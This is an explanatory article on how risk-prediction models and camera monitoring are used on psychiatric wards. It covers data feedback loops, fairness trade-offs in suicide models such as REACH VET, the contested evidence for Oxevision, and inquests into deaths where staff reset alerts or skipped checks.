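The two groups behave identically, but the record shows 57% more incidents among patients brought in by police. A model trained on this record will give higher scores to future patients who arrive with police. Staff will then watch those patients more closely and record more incidents.

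How the ward uses the data determines whether this loop continues. If staff keep everyone with two or more recorded incidents under closer observation, the same 60 patients in the first group and 20 in the second will qualify every month, and the original decision will seem correct each time. If the ward instead divides its 80 places for closer observation between the groups in proportion to their recorded incidents, about 49 will go to the first group and 31 to the second. The next month's record will then show 198 incidents against 162, and the gap will keep shrinking. Fixed thresholds are therefore riskier here, and most flags use them. The loop should be weaker for serious assaults, which staff would notice even without closer observation, than for threats and shouting.

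The example is invented, but some real data fit it. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* reports separate results for veterans recently seen by the VHA's justice programmes, most of them after an arrest, a court case or prison. Their monthly suicide rate was about two and a half times that of VHA patients overall, but their combined rate of suicide attempts and deaths, mostly attempts, was ten times that of patients overall. Attempts may really be that much more common in this group, but they may also be recorded more often. Deaths enter national records either way, while an attempt counts only if somebody documents it, and these veterans have more officials and clinicians around them who might do so.

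Documentation of past self-harm varies widely between countries. *Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments* examined 62,467 emergency visits for self-harm in 18 countries. In 86% of them, prior self-harm was coded as unknown. Country alone predicted, with an AUROC of 0.948, whether the answer was missing. Where staff recorded an answer less often, a larger share of the recorded answers were positive, presumably because staff tended to record one only when there was a history to report. A model could easily treat differences in how hospitals keep records as differences in their patients' risk.

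### When prevention looks like a false alarm

Closer attention can also make recorded risk too low, because it prevents incidents. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would become aggressive without extra attention. Nurses spend time with all 100 and prevent 20 of the 30 incidents. The record then shows 10 correct flags and 90 false alarms, so the positive predictive value appears to be 10%, even though the group's risk without the extra attention was 30%.

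This also distorts comparisons between groups. If nurses had prevented only five incidents in a second group of 100 with the same risk, its record would show 75 false alarms. The first group would seem to have more false flags because staff had prevented more incidents in it. Some of the patients in the Canadian study whom staff rated as high risk may have stayed calm because somebody acted on the rating, which is presumably why Dharma and colleagues call those ratings only potentially biased. As with restraint, a model retrained on such data would give lower scores to the patients whose incidents staff had prevented. Staff would then stop spending extra time with them, and the incidents would return.

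In outpatient care, the effect seems to be small. The REACH VET accuracy study used data from 2018, when the programme was already contacting flagged veterans, and found that 5.2% of flags were followed by a suicide attempt or death. An earlier evaluation had found that the programme reduced the probability of a documented suicide attempt by 5% and had no effect on deaths. If that was also true in 2018, the figure would have been 5.5% without the programme. *Stability of Suicide Risk Prediction Models During Changes in Health Care Delivery* likewise found that a self-harm model built on visits from 2009 to mid-2015 performed about as well on newer visits, although the health systems had been introducing prevention programmes.

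Wards probably have a bigger problem, since an hour with a nurse can prevent more than a phone call can. A hospital could measure the model more fairly by running it for a few months without showing anyone the scores. Staff would still act on their own worries, but the flags wouldn't change what they did. Once the flags are live, staff should record what they did after each one, so that researchers can separate the flags nobody acted on from those that led to help.

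### Suicide models tend to miss people instead

Research on suicide and self-harm also finds that accuracy differs between groups, but the usual concern is missed cases. *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide* (Coley, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) tested two models on nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits. Both predicted suicide within 90 days accurately for White, Hispanic and Asian patients. Coley's team warned that the models might bring fewer benefits and more harm to Black patients, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and patients with no recorded race or ethnicity. One likely reason is that models are trained to perform well across all patients together, and learning patterns that matter only in a small group improves overall performance very little.

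*Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 755,322 visits to a Massachusetts health system. Among patients who would not attempt suicide, the models correctly classified about the same share of Black and White patients. But they detected a smaller share of attempts by Black patients than by White patients, and in some tests detected none by Black patients. These results are very uncertain because the test data included only 12 attempts by Black patients in mental health care and one in primary care, where missing that one attempt was enough to give a sensitivity of zero.

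Models can also be less accurate for women, particularly where most patients are men. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* studied a group that was 92% male. A model that used only administrative data had an AUROC of 0.57 for men and 0.49 for women, which is no better than guessing. Adding information about social circumstances raised the AUROC to 0.59 for men and 0.53 for women. The choice of predictors can also disadvantage women. According to The Markup's *VA uses a suicide prevention algorithm to decide who gets extra help* (2024), officials considered including military sexual trauma in the original REACH VET model but left it out, although it affects a far greater percentage of women than men.

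Other studies found little difference. *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits*, which covered more than two million visits, reports similar performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. But only 899 of those visits were followed by a suicide, so small groups may have had too few deaths to reveal a gap. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* found differences by race and sex, but most of the confidence intervals overlapped and some were very wide. Some models probably work less well for Black patients and women, but a hospital can't assume that its own model does without testing it.

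The two sets of findings are compatible because an aggression model can overestimate a patient's risk while a suicide model underestimates it. A Black man on a ward could be restricted because he was falsely flagged for violence, and also miss help because the suicide model scored him too low. The studies involve different hospitals, so they don't show how often both errors happen to the same patient.

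### Why equal treatment has several meanings

The REACH VET figures show a difficulty with judging fairness by false positive rates, because veterans involved with the legal system had a far higher rate than other veterans but did somewhat better on two other measures of accuracy. They made up 0.8% of VHA patients but 11.8% of those flagged. Among veterans who neither attempted suicide nor died by it in the following month, the published counts imply that the model flagged about 1.4% of the legal-involved group and less than 0.1% of everyone else, a roughly seventeenfold difference. But 6.8% of the flags for this group were correct, compared with 5.2% overall, and the model identified 28% of the group's suicide attempts and deaths, compared with 14.5% overall.

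The conflict comes from the base rates. If p is a group's base rate and PPV the positive predictive value, then

false positive rate = sensitivity × p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60% and a PPV of 30% in two groups, with base rates of 10% and 20%. Its false positive rates must then be 15.6% and 35%. They can be equal only if the sensitivity or the PPV differs between the groups, or if the model is perfect. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* traces the debate to COMPAS, software that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. The software falsely flagged Black defendants as high risk twice as often as White ones. Researchers have since proposed many definitions of fairness, and no imperfect model can satisfy all of them when base rates differ.

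### What the remedies give up

A hospital can equalise false positive rates by setting a higher threshold for the group that gets more false flags. For legal-involved veterans, this would cut false flags from about 690 a month to about 40, but it would almost certainly also lose most of the 50 correct flags. That would be a mistake where a flag leads to a phone call, but it could be justified on a ward where a flag for aggression leads to lost leave or seclusion. Either way, two patients with the same score would get different treatment because of the group they belong to.

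Removing a sensitive variable is simpler but often achieves little. REACH VET did not use legal involvement as a predictor, yet legal-involved veterans were still heavily overrepresented among those it flagged, because other facts in their records carried much of the same information. Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes the performance of REACH VET 2.0, which no longer uses race, as equitable across demographic groups, but this claim comes from people involved in the work. Hospitals should still record race, since they can't compare error rates between racial groups without it. ConsultantLive's *Can AI Make the Emergency Department Safer for Patients and Providers* describes a model whose developers excluded race from the inputs but used it to check for fairness.

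Including race in a model can sometimes narrow the gap in performance between groups. It did so in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* without changing the overall AUROC, but partly because the AUROC for Black patients fell from 0.79 to 0.76.

Developers can also change how a model is trained. *Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health* (2022) found that gender played an unexpected role in a Dutch model that predicted which psychiatric patients would receive benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. The researchers tried reweighing, which makes some past patients count more in training so that gender and the outcome are no longer linked. The model then fits the records less closely, which is sensible if the link came from prejudice but harmful if it reflected a real difference in need.

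Recalibrating the model for each group corrects its probabilities but relies entirely on the record. In the police example, a recalibrated model would still rate patients who arrived with police as 57% more dangerous. Simple recalibration also doesn't change the order of patients within a group, so it can't help identify those the model ranks too low.

Training a separate model for a group can change that order. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* trained one for legal-involved veterans. The PPV rose by 0.7 percentage points and the share of missed cases fell by almost two points, which would bring care to about five more patients a month who needed it. The retrained model did not predict more of the deaths than the original. Smaller groups may not supply enough data even for gains this small. In the cancer study, separate models by race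 lowered accuracy for every group, most of all for minorities.

The last option is to use the model's errors to look for bias in the service. *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias* did this with Dutch health records. A model of hospital admissions missed 34.9% of cases among patients of non-Western background and 33.3% among Dutch patients. The researchers traced which groups of diagnoses contributed most to the misses, and they suggest that clinicians may be under-recognising risk in non-Western patients. The gap is small, and the errors alone can't show whether the fault lies with the clinicians or the model.

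This approach would not help patients whom a model wrongly flags today, but it is the only remedy that could correct the records. Dharma and colleagues argue that addressing factors such as police admission and housing may be the key to better care. A hospital could begin by asking a second nurse to rate new patients without knowing how they arrived. If the second nurse gave lower ratings than the first to patients brought in by the police, the hospital would have found a bias that it could correct before training another model on the ratings.

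## Do wards with camera monitoring see less self-harm?

To find out whether cameras make wards safer, researchers have to compare self-harm on wards with and without them. Error rates aren't enough, because even an accurate alert achieves nothing if nobody responds to it. Almost all the researchers who have tried this comparison studied Oxevision, and employees of its maker, Oxehealth, co-wrote the main papers.

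### Two monitored wards in Coventry

Ndebele, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Non-contact monitoring to support care in acute inpatient mental health*, compared four acute wards at one hospital in Coventry over 24 months. None used the Oxevision monitoring system in 2018. In 2019, a 22-bed women's ward and a 20-bed men's ward used it alongside their usual care, while a women's ward and a men's ward with 20 beds each continued without it. The researchers chose comparison wards with similar patients and ways of working.

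They took incidents of self-harm in bedrooms and en-suite bathrooms from the trust's reporting system and adjusted for how full each ward was.

| Incidents per 1,000 occupied bed-days | 2018 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bedroom self-harm, monitored wards | 8.89 | 6.94 | −22% |
| All bedroom self-harm, comparison wards | 9.07 | 12.63 | +39% |
| Ligature incidents, monitored wards | 5.01 | 3.61 | −28% |
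| Ligature incidents, comparison wards | 5.14 | 7.10 | +38% |

The paper's main results are a 44% fall in bedroom self-harm and a 48% fall in ligature incidents. Both figures measure the change on the monitored wards relative to the change on the comparison wards. For all self-harm, the calculation is

(6.94 / 8.89) / (12.63 / 9.07) = 0.78 / 1.39 = 0.56

The monitored wards had 44% less self-harm than they would have had if their rate had risen as it did on the comparison wards, which had no cameras. Their rate actually fell by 22%, and the rest of the 44% difference comes from the unexplained rise on the comparison wards.

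Two of the four authors worked for the trust and two for Oxehealth, the supplier. The study had no outside grant, so each employer paid for its own staff's time. The Oxehealth authors declared a financial interest in the company.

### How far four wards can be trusted

The closest public examination of these figures came at the Lampard Inquiry (2026), which is investigating the deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex between 2000 and 2023. QEB Hollis Whiteman's *Hearings Resume in The Lampard Inquiry* (2026) describes it as the first statutory public inquiry in England to focus specifically on mental health services. As a statutory inquiry, it can compel organisations to hand over evidence, and it had issued 14 notices requiring them to do so by July 2026. But according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Opening Statement of Counsel to the Inquiry* (2026), it could not yet say how many patients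 had died, partly because it was still waiting for an accurate list from EPUT, the main provider.

The Inquiry asked two statisticians at the University of Oxford, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, to appraise 45 papers on Oxevision and related systems. In evidence on 23 July 2026, they said that comparison wards made the Coventry study better than a simple before-and-after study, which can't separate the effect of cameras from other changes at the same time, such as in staffing. But the researchers did not choose at random which wards got cameras, and nobody knows why self-harm rose on the comparison wards.

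The 22% fall was not statistically significant. If the cameras had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time (p = 0.32), and the confidence interval included a 19% rise. The 44% figure was significant (p < 0.002), but only because self-harm rose on the comparison wards. In a published critique, Chua and colleagues argued that comparing a fall on one group of wards with a rise on another exaggerates the benefit. Donnelly and Christodoulou considered this criticism fair.

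Comparing the change on wards with cameras to the change on wards without them is still the right approach in principle. If self-harm had fallen on 50 wards with cameras and risen on 50 without, the rise would be good evidence of what would have happened on the camera wards without cameras. But each group had only two wards, so the rise could easily be due to which patients were admitted. At full occupancy, the 22% fall amounts to about 30 fewer incidents in a year, which is as many as one patient would have if she harmed herself every other day for two months.

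Ndebele and colleagues resampled patients instead of incidents to account for patients who had several incidents. This method doesn't account for events that affect a whole ward, such as the arrival of a new manager or the loss of several experienced nurses. The researchers asked ward managers about other explanations, which is a sensible check, but managers could only report those they had noticed.

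Some features of the study support its finding. The two groups had almost the same rate in 2018, so the fall is unlikely to be just a return to normal after an exceptionally bad year. Between a quarter and a third of patients on the monitored wards did not have the system switched on, which would make any benefit look smaller. All 15 staff who answered a questionnaire said Oxevision had revealed incidents they would otherwise have missed, and finding more incidents should raise the recorded rate.

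The result that best fits how the system works concerns ligature incidents in bathrooms, where a long stay triggers an alert. These incidents fell by 66% on the monitored wards and rose by only 5% on the others, so little of the difference comes from the comparison wards getting worse. The result is a good reason to run a larger study, but it is based on a drop from roughly 22 incidents to seven, in a further analysis of a subset of the data. The researchers counted only incidents in bedrooms and bathrooms, so they also could not tell whether some self-harm had moved to other parts of the ward.

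### Adding more trusts

In *Reduced self-harm on acute mental health wards*, Kekic, Rose and colleagues (2024) combined results from 12 monitored wards in five trusts, including the one in Coventry, to get a larger sample. They compared self-harm before installation with self-harm 5 to 12 months after. They reported an average fall of 38.9% for the four trusts that had comparison wards, and wrote that the system could "consistently help staff to prevent self-harm".

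Results varied widely between individual wards, from a 53% fall to a 58% rise, and none was statistically significant, as *The enforced use of cameras in patients’ bedrooms*, a critique on the mental health research blog The Mental Elf, points out. The combined figure had a confidence interval of 7% to 60%, and it stopped being significant when the researchers left out one trust with an unusually low starting rate.

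Part of the difficulty lies in how they combined the results. A fixed-effect meta-analysis, the method they used, takes a weighted average:

combined effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights

Each weight is 1 divided by the variance of that study's estimate, so precise studies count for more. The method assumes that cameras have the same true effect everywhere and that results differ only by chance. Suppose self-harm halves at one trust and rises by 20% at another, with equally precise estimates. Averaging the logarithms of the two ratios, as is usual, gives a combined fall of about 23%. If the results differ because staff at the first trust respond to alerts and staff at the second ignore them, that figure is wrong for both trusts. The confidence interval will also be too narrow, because it leaves out the real differences between trusts.

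The Mental Elf describes further problems with the data. Two monitored wards shared one comparison ward, some comparison periods covered different dates, and the researchers excluded 15 outliers from the main analysis, though they reportedly included them in an appendix. Patients who harm themselves very often can distort an average, but they are also the patients a safety system most needs to help. The data cover January 2018 to March 2022, which includes the pandemic, when life on the wards changed for reasons unrelated to cameras.

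The *Journal of Psychiatric and Mental Health Nursing* retracted the paper for a different reason. All four authors worked for Oxehealth and had listed it as their affiliation, but they had not declared it as a conflict of interest. The peer reviewers could not have known about the conflict because the journal hides authors' names and affiliations from them. According to the account of the retraction notice that Donnelly gave at the Lampard Inquiry, the editors investigated and confirmed the omission before retracting the paper, and Kekic disagreed on behalf of all the authors. The retraction does not show that the numbers are wrong. The better reasons to doubt the 39% are the variation between wards and its dependence on a single trust.

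In 2026 Kekic published an extended analysis covering six trusts and five outcomes: self-harm, falls, assaults, physical restraint and rapid tranquillisation (medication given urgently to calm a patient). Kekic claims only a "promising association" and calls for studies with stronger controls. The paper also includes results for each trust and ward, so readers can see how they vary. But Donnelly and Christodoulou found no formal test of how much the results differed, and the analysis again assumes a single true effect. Any bias in the original studies carries over into the combined figure. Stop Oxevision, a group that campaigns against the cameras, links to a critique of the analysis in *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026). The critique's main claim is that four of the five outcomes had no statistically significant association with the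 system.

The group has also published a response to a study by Dewa and colleagues of how patients and staff experience the system. The two statisticians praised the study for involving patient advisers. This kind of research can uncover harms that incident counts leave out, such as fear of being watched, but it can't measure whether self-harm goes down.

### What the official reviews found

Health technology agencies and regulators have looked for better evidence and found little. Health Technology Wales' *Topic Exploration Report* (2024) found three usable studies: the Coventry comparison and two economic models. All three came from the same trust, and the agency warned that their patients might overlap, in which case the same success could be counted several times. It asked for research at other sites, randomised if possible.

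The CQC review, which drew on 68 documents and 11 interviews, found limited evidence that cameras reduce self-harm, most of it from the Coventry study. People with experience of the technology suggested that it could increase the risk of self-harm or change its form. Their accounts can't establish how often that happens, but they are a reason to measure harm as well as benefit in any trial. One trust reported 26% less restraint on four psychiatric intensive care units, which treat the most disturbed patients, although some people regarded the cameras themselves as a restriction.

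Griffiths and colleagues systematically reviewed studies of camera monitoring and other surveillance, such as body-worn cameras and GPS tracking, but found the studies too different to combine. King's College London's *Little evidence to support increasing use of surveillance technology* summarises the review as finding little evidence that these technologies are effective for managing self-harm or aggression.

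Donnelly and Christodoulou were slightly more favourable. They told the Lampard Inquiry that the evidence gives "low to moderate support" to the idea that such systems improve some safety outcomes, but that the size and cause of any effect are substantially uncertain. They found no strong, independent evidence that Oxevision improves patient safety. The studies of its pulse and breathing readings were more convincing, but covered only a specific range of skin tones, and tattoos could interfere with the readings.

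The Lampard Inquiry's *Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence Paper* (2026) describes a review that NELFT, a trust in north-east London, completed in July 2025. The review found insufficient evidence that Oxevision met its intended outcomes and recommended removing it from all patient bedrooms. This does not show that Oxevision has no benefit, but the lack of evidence makes the loss of privacy harder to justify.

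### Savings that depend on fewer observations

Hospitals also have a financial reason to install cameras. Economists at the York Health Economics Consortium, with funding from Oxehealth, estimated that the system would save a psychiatric intensive care unit about £72,000 a year. Most of the estimated saving came from fewer hours of one-to-one observation, which often requires expensive agency staff.

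The economists assumed a 7% cut in those hours, based on a before-and-after study at one site, but the confidence interval extended to a 41% increase. When they left observation out, the annual saving fell to £1,140 per ward. A similar model for acute wards used a 20% cut, with an interval from a 36% cut to a 13% increase, and without that cut the system no longer saved money. Health Technology Wales described the intensive-care result as robust to changes in the assumptions. Donnelly and Christodoulou called it highly fragile, which seems much more accurate, because the saving nearly disappears when one uncertain assumption is removed.

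The journal retracted another cost study, by Buckley and colleagues, on 15 July 2026, eight days before the statisticians gave evidence. It cited inconsistent data sources, poorly justified assumptions and a risk of bias that the researchers had not adequately addressed. They also lacked access to the clinical data from all five studies behind their model. All the researchers agreed to the retraction. According to the paper, the company was jointly involved in the decision to publish.

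Even a real reduction in one-to-one observation could be good or bad for patients. Donnelly noted that a patient might sleep better without interruptions, or might go longer without seeing anyone and feel less safe. The economic models include the hours saved but not these effects.

### The company's case

Oxehealth's *Safer, smarter mental health care* advertises a "scientifically proven" impact, including less self-harm, a much stronger claim than the one in Kekic's 2026 paper. The company's barrister, Fiona Scolding, was more careful at the Inquiry, where she suggested to the statisticians that clinicians often rely on observational studies, that manufacturers commonly fund medical research, and that large studies are difficult in mental health because there are fewer beds than in general hospitals.

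The statisticians largely agreed that observational evidence is useful and that company funding is common. But they said good company-funded research has safeguards, such as publishing the analysis plan in advance or having someone analyse the data without knowing which group had the intervention. Christodoulou thought the shortage of large studies might be due more to how researchers design mental health studies than to the number of patients.

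Staff also describe incidents in which the system helped. A ward manager in Coventry recalled a handful of times when a bathroom alert let staff step in before the next 15-minute check. A nurse worried about a patient used the video that accompanies a pulse reading, saw the patient preparing to harm herself and reached her in time. These accounts are believable and show how a camera could prevent an injury.

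Measuring how many injuries the cameras prevent requires a comparison with similar wards without cameras. A count of incidents in which the system assisted staff is not enough, even across hundreds of wards. Suppose a ward records 50 such incidents in a year. Without the system, a nurse doing the usual checks might have discovered 35 of them in time, leaving 15 that the cameras prevented from becoming worse. If staff had also begun to visit bedrooms less often and missed 15 incidents they would once have caught, the overall benefit would be zero, but the count would still be 50. The count would also rise if patients began to harm themselves more often.

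### A trial that could answer the question

Donnelly and Christodoulou knew of no randomised trial of Oxevision on psychiatric wards, but said one was possible. A trial could randomise patients, bedrooms or whole wards. Randomising wards would probably work best, because the same nurses look after everyone on a ward, and watching a tablet for some patients could change how often they visit the others. Researchers could draw lots to decide which wards get cameras immediately and which get them a year later. Hospitals that want the system would then be easier to recruit, and the waiting wards would provide a comparison during the first year.

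Scolding objected that researchers shouldn't withhold a treatment they know to be useful. Donnelly accepted the principle but said it doesn't apply when the benefit is still uncertain. Many hospitals already don't use cameras, so patients in the comparison group would receive ordinary care.

The trial would need many more wards than the Coventry study. A standard formula for trials that randomise whole wards gives a rough number:

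wards per group = 1 + 7.84 × [(a + b) / t + k²(a² + b²)] / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the rates of self-harm per 1,000 bed-days without and with cameras, t is the number of bed-days observed on each ward, in thousands, and k measures how much wards' underlying rates vary relative to their average. The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual significance level. Suppose the rate without cameras is 9, as it was in Coventry in 2018, each ward contributes 7,000 bed-days and k is 0.5. The trial would need 16 wards in each group to detect a 44% fall and 71 to detect a 22% fall. Data from the year before the trial would reduce the number of wards needed by showing which wards already had high rates, but a few patients with very frequent self-harm could increase it.

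Refusals would make the effect harder to detect. Stop Oxevision reports that EPUT now leaves the system off unless a patient gives informed consent. If two-thirds of patients agree and the cameras reduce their self-harm by 30%, self-harm across the ward will fall by only 20%, assuming both groups started with the same rate. Researchers should still count everyone on the ward, because patients who refuse may differ from those who agree, and hospitals need to know how installing the system affects self-harm among all their patients.

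They should also record self-harm everywhere on the ward, how serious each injury was, and how often staff used restraint or one-to-one observation. Patients should help choose the other outcomes, which might include sleep, distress and contact with nurses. The protocol would have to specify whether staff may use the camera in place of visits to the room, because a trial that adds alerts to the usual checks can't show whether reducing those checks is safe. An independent team should hold the data and publish the results whatever they are. Even a trial this large could not show whether cameras prevent suicide, because suicide on wards is too rare.

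Trusts that want to remove their cameras could provide similar evidence. A trust could switch them off in stages, taking the wards in random order, and compare self-harm on wards that had lost the system with self-harm on those still waiting. Several trusts would have to do this together to include enough wards, but none would have to install new cameras.

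## What do staff do when a flag appears?

A flag helps a patient only if staff notice it, believe it, check on the patient and do something useful. They also have to record what happened, because the next shift will rely on the record. The nurse who found Maya crying on the floor did all of this, but any step can fail. If staff complete each of the first four steps 90% of the time, about a third of correct flags won't help the patient.

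### A pop-up or an icon

Clinicians can easily overlook a risk score on a screen full of other information. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether interrupting clinicians works better. The trial took place in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States, not in psychiatric care. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, carry a higher risk of suicide, but some of the clinics did not routinely ask patients about it.

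When a patient checked in, a model estimated the chance of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the software randomly assigned the appointment to one of two alerts. One was a pop-up prompt that the clinician had to deal with or dismiss. The other was a small notice in the patient's summary panel saying that the risk score was elevated. If the clinician hovered over the notice, the same prompt opened. Over six months, 596 of 7,732 appointments reached the threshold, involving 561 patients and 71 clinicians.

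| | Pop-up | Notice only |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contain an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The first difference is about an 11-fold higher rate. The researchers call it 18-fold, but 18 is the odds ratio. In the previous year, before either prompt existed, 8% of comparable appointments had an assessment in the notes. The pop-up therefore nearly tripled the rate of documented assessments, while the notice seems to have had no effect. The trial can't show whether clinicians overlooked the notice or saw it and ignored it.

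Even with the pop-up, clinicians chose not to assess the patient in 58% of appointments. When they did choose to, about half left no assessment in the notes. Some may have asked the questions without writing down the answers, and others may have clicked the button just to clear the screen.

Clinicians who doubted the prompt may have had good reason. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, so if the model was well calibrated, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide within 30 days. Walsh and colleagues found no documented attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group. Assessments can't explain the lack of attempts, since most patients didn't have one. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, but the model probably greatly overestimated the risk for these patients.

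The trial was too small to measure an effect on suicide attempts or deaths. It had no randomised group without a prompt, and it didn't test whether the assessments led to better treatment. It is good evidence that a pop-up gets more attention than a notice when pop-ups are rare, as they were in this trial, where they averaged about four per clinician over six months. A nurse on a ward with camera monitoring could receive more false alerts than that in a single shift, and might soon start dismissing them.

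### Three deaths on monitored wards

On a psychiatric ward, staff who respond to an alert have to go to the patient's room. The best public evidence of what happens when nobody goes comes from inquests, in which a coroner, sometimes with a jury, establishes how someone died. Three patients of EPUT, the Essex trust, died after incidents on wards that used Oxevision. The inquests' findings differ in places from what families and news reports have since said.

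In April 2021 staff at the St Aubyn Centre in Colchester found Elise Sebastian, an autistic 16-year-old, unresponsive in her bedroom. She died two days later. The inquest jury found two probable main causes. The first was that staff carried out observations badly because they were short-staffed, and falsified the forms. The second was that Elise was able to get into her bedroom and nobody had considered what observation she would need there. The jury concluded that neglect contributed to her death.

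The coroner, Sonia Hayes, gives more detail in *Elise Sebastian* (2026), a report asking the trust to act to prevent future deaths. Staff should have kept Elise in sight whenever she was in her bedroom. Oxevision images showed her going in alone at about 18:10, and staff found her at about 18:29. The person responsible during her admission had around 66 observations to do in an hour, or one every 55 seconds, which Hayes called logistically impossible.

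The ward was one of the first at the trust to try Oxevision. According to BBC News' *Neglect at unit led to teenager's death*, poor Wi-Fi had put the tablets out of action, leaving only the fixed monitor in the office. Managers overseeing the project had told the ward to have someone watch that monitor until the Wi-Fi worked, but the ward never did, so it had no dependable way of receiving alerts. Its clinical lead, who had repeatedly warned senior managers that the unit was short of staff, told the inquest that he hadn't thought watching the monitor was a good use of staff time.

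Somebody may have muted the alarm, but the inquest into Elise's death did not establish this as a cause. BBC News reported that the inquest heard the alarm was muted, and later coverage often presents this as a finding. However, Hayes recorded that witnesses disagreed about whether staff could mute the alarm or turn it down. She established only that a doctor had once turned down the volume in an incident unrelated to Elise's death. The jury's conclusion doesn't mention the alarm.

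The evidence about alerts is much clearer in the case of Morgan-Rose Hart, an 18-year-old who died in July 2022 after an incident on Chelmer Ward in Harlow. Hayes's *Morgan-Rose Hart* (2023) includes the jury's finding that staff missed critical observations and that alerts "were muted or reset without the correct procedures being adhered to". The trust required staff to check in person on any patient who had been in the bathroom for more than three minutes. The alert appeared, but somebody reset it at 15:31 without checking on her. Staff found her at 16:20, about 50 minutes later.

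During the afternoon, staff tried several times to take her pulse and breathing rate through Oxevision. They couldn't get a reading because she was in the bathroom. The screen showed this, but nobody went to look. Her last physical check had been at 14:06, and staff had falsified later entries in the observation record. The software had detected what it was supposed to detect, so a more accurate model would have made no difference.

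The trust never identified the person who reset the alert, because its security pass records were inaccurate and staff borrowed one another's passes. A visitor's pass issued that day also opened the nursing office. INQUEST (2023), a charity that supports bereaved families, reports that most of the ward's staff said they had not been trained in Oxevision. Someone without training might not know that staff must visit the patient before resetting an alert. The jury concluded that Morgan-Rose died by misadventure and that neglect contributed to the death. Misadventure broadly means that a deliberate act had an unintended fatal result.

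Sophie Alderman, 27, died in her room at Rochford Hospital in August 2022. The jury's conclusion was again misadventure, according to BBC News' *Woman's death at Rochford mental health unit 'misadventure'*. The jury did not comment on the wider circumstances, the Basildon Standard reports, and Alderman's mother, Tammy Smith, was disappointed that the conclusion was so brief.

Smith has since told the Lampard Inquiry that she believes Oxevision was unsafe and added to her daughter's paranoia. In LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients to be examined*, she also says that the alerts failed to protect Sophie and that there is no clear record that Sophie understood or agreed to the camera. The jury's short conclusion neither supports nor contradicts these claims, but the Inquiry can look at the wider circumstances that the jury left out.

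### Have remote checks replaced visits?

Families and campaigners argue that these deaths are part of a pattern of staff looking at a screen instead of going to see the patient. The strongest support comes from the jury in Morgan-Rose's case, which found that staff carried out observations mainly through Oxevision, except those at one of the higher levels. The observation sheets led Hayes to think that some staff might have been using the system instead of face-to-face checks, and she still considered this a risk in December 2023.

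The law firm Ison Harrison describes the inquest of Nicholas Markham, where the evidence showed that he died after staff had not physically checked him for many hours overnight. This raised concerns about their reliance on Oxevision. His family had repeatedly warned staff about his physical health, including hypothermia and heavy sedation. A visit can reveal signs of physical decline that a reading doesn't measure, such as cold skin or confusion.

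At the Lampard Inquiry in October 2026, Peter Mant, a lawyer for more than 70 bereaved families, said that remote monitoring had too often replaced direct observation and that staff and managers were confused about the rules. The Inquiry also heard that five EPUT patients had died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years while the system was monitoring them, according to UA.News' *Families call for ban on cameras in England's psychiatric wards*, which relays a report by the Guardian. We can't tell from that number how dangerous the system is without knowing how many patients it monitored and how many similar patients died without it.

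Lio, which makes Oxevision, denies that the system replaces nurses. Its head of patient safety, Laura Cozens, told Channel 4 News' *Why cameras in mental health bedrooms are under scrutiny* that technology can't replace a conversation or a clinical assessment. She also said that the company doesn't tell hospitals how to use the system. But a product meant to supplement visits can still replace them on a ward where staff don't have time for all their checks.

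Short staffing also causes missed visits. The tablets on Elise's ward didn't work, but staff had far too many observations to complete and falsified the record anyway. Short staffing would have caused missed checks there even without Oxevision. A working system could make the problem worse by giving an overworked nurse a reason to believe a missed visit doesn't matter.

The inquests show that remote checks replaced visits on at least one ward, but not how often this happens elsewhere. Coroners investigate deaths, so they rarely examine wards where nurses see an alert, go to the room and help.

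Accounts from the system's supporters have a similar weakness. LBC reports Cozens's figure of 1,774 incidents in which the system helped staff respond to a patient who might otherwise have come to serious harm. She has also said that it prevented falls on a dementia ward and reduced paperwork. Alerts may well have kept some of those patients safe, but without comparison wards the company's count can't show how many.

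Remote readings may also improve patients' sleep, but only if they replace visits by staff with torches. A hospital therefore can't promise quieter nights while insisting that the cameras never replace visits. It could reasonably decide that some patients would benefit from fewer night visits, but it should choose those patients carefully and ask them first. If it leaves the decision to a tired nurse during the night, the patients who miss a visit may be those who need one most.

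Priya Singh, a solicitor for some of the families, also argues in Channel 4 News' *The mental health patients being monitored by controversial camera system* that a patient who is moving around may still be distressed, so somebody has to go in and ask. A visit lets patients mention something they would never press a call button for. These conversations are hard to count, so a hospital could lose many of them without noticing any change in its safety figures.

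### What monitoring is like for patients

"Loretta", who has worked in mental health for more than a decade, told Channel 4 News that she had pressed her managers over privacy and consent when her workplace introduced Oxevision. About a year after she helped change how staff could use it, she became ill and was detained in hospital. She says staff used the camera in her room after she had refused consent.

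She was so distressed that she moved her mattress into the cramped bathroom and slept there, although the shower came on every couple of hours and soaked her. A system meant to keep her safe had left her cold, wet and short of sleep while she was seriously ill. Sleeping there would probably also have triggered the alert for long bathroom stays, and staff who didn't know why she was there could easily have taken it as a sign that her illness was getting worse.

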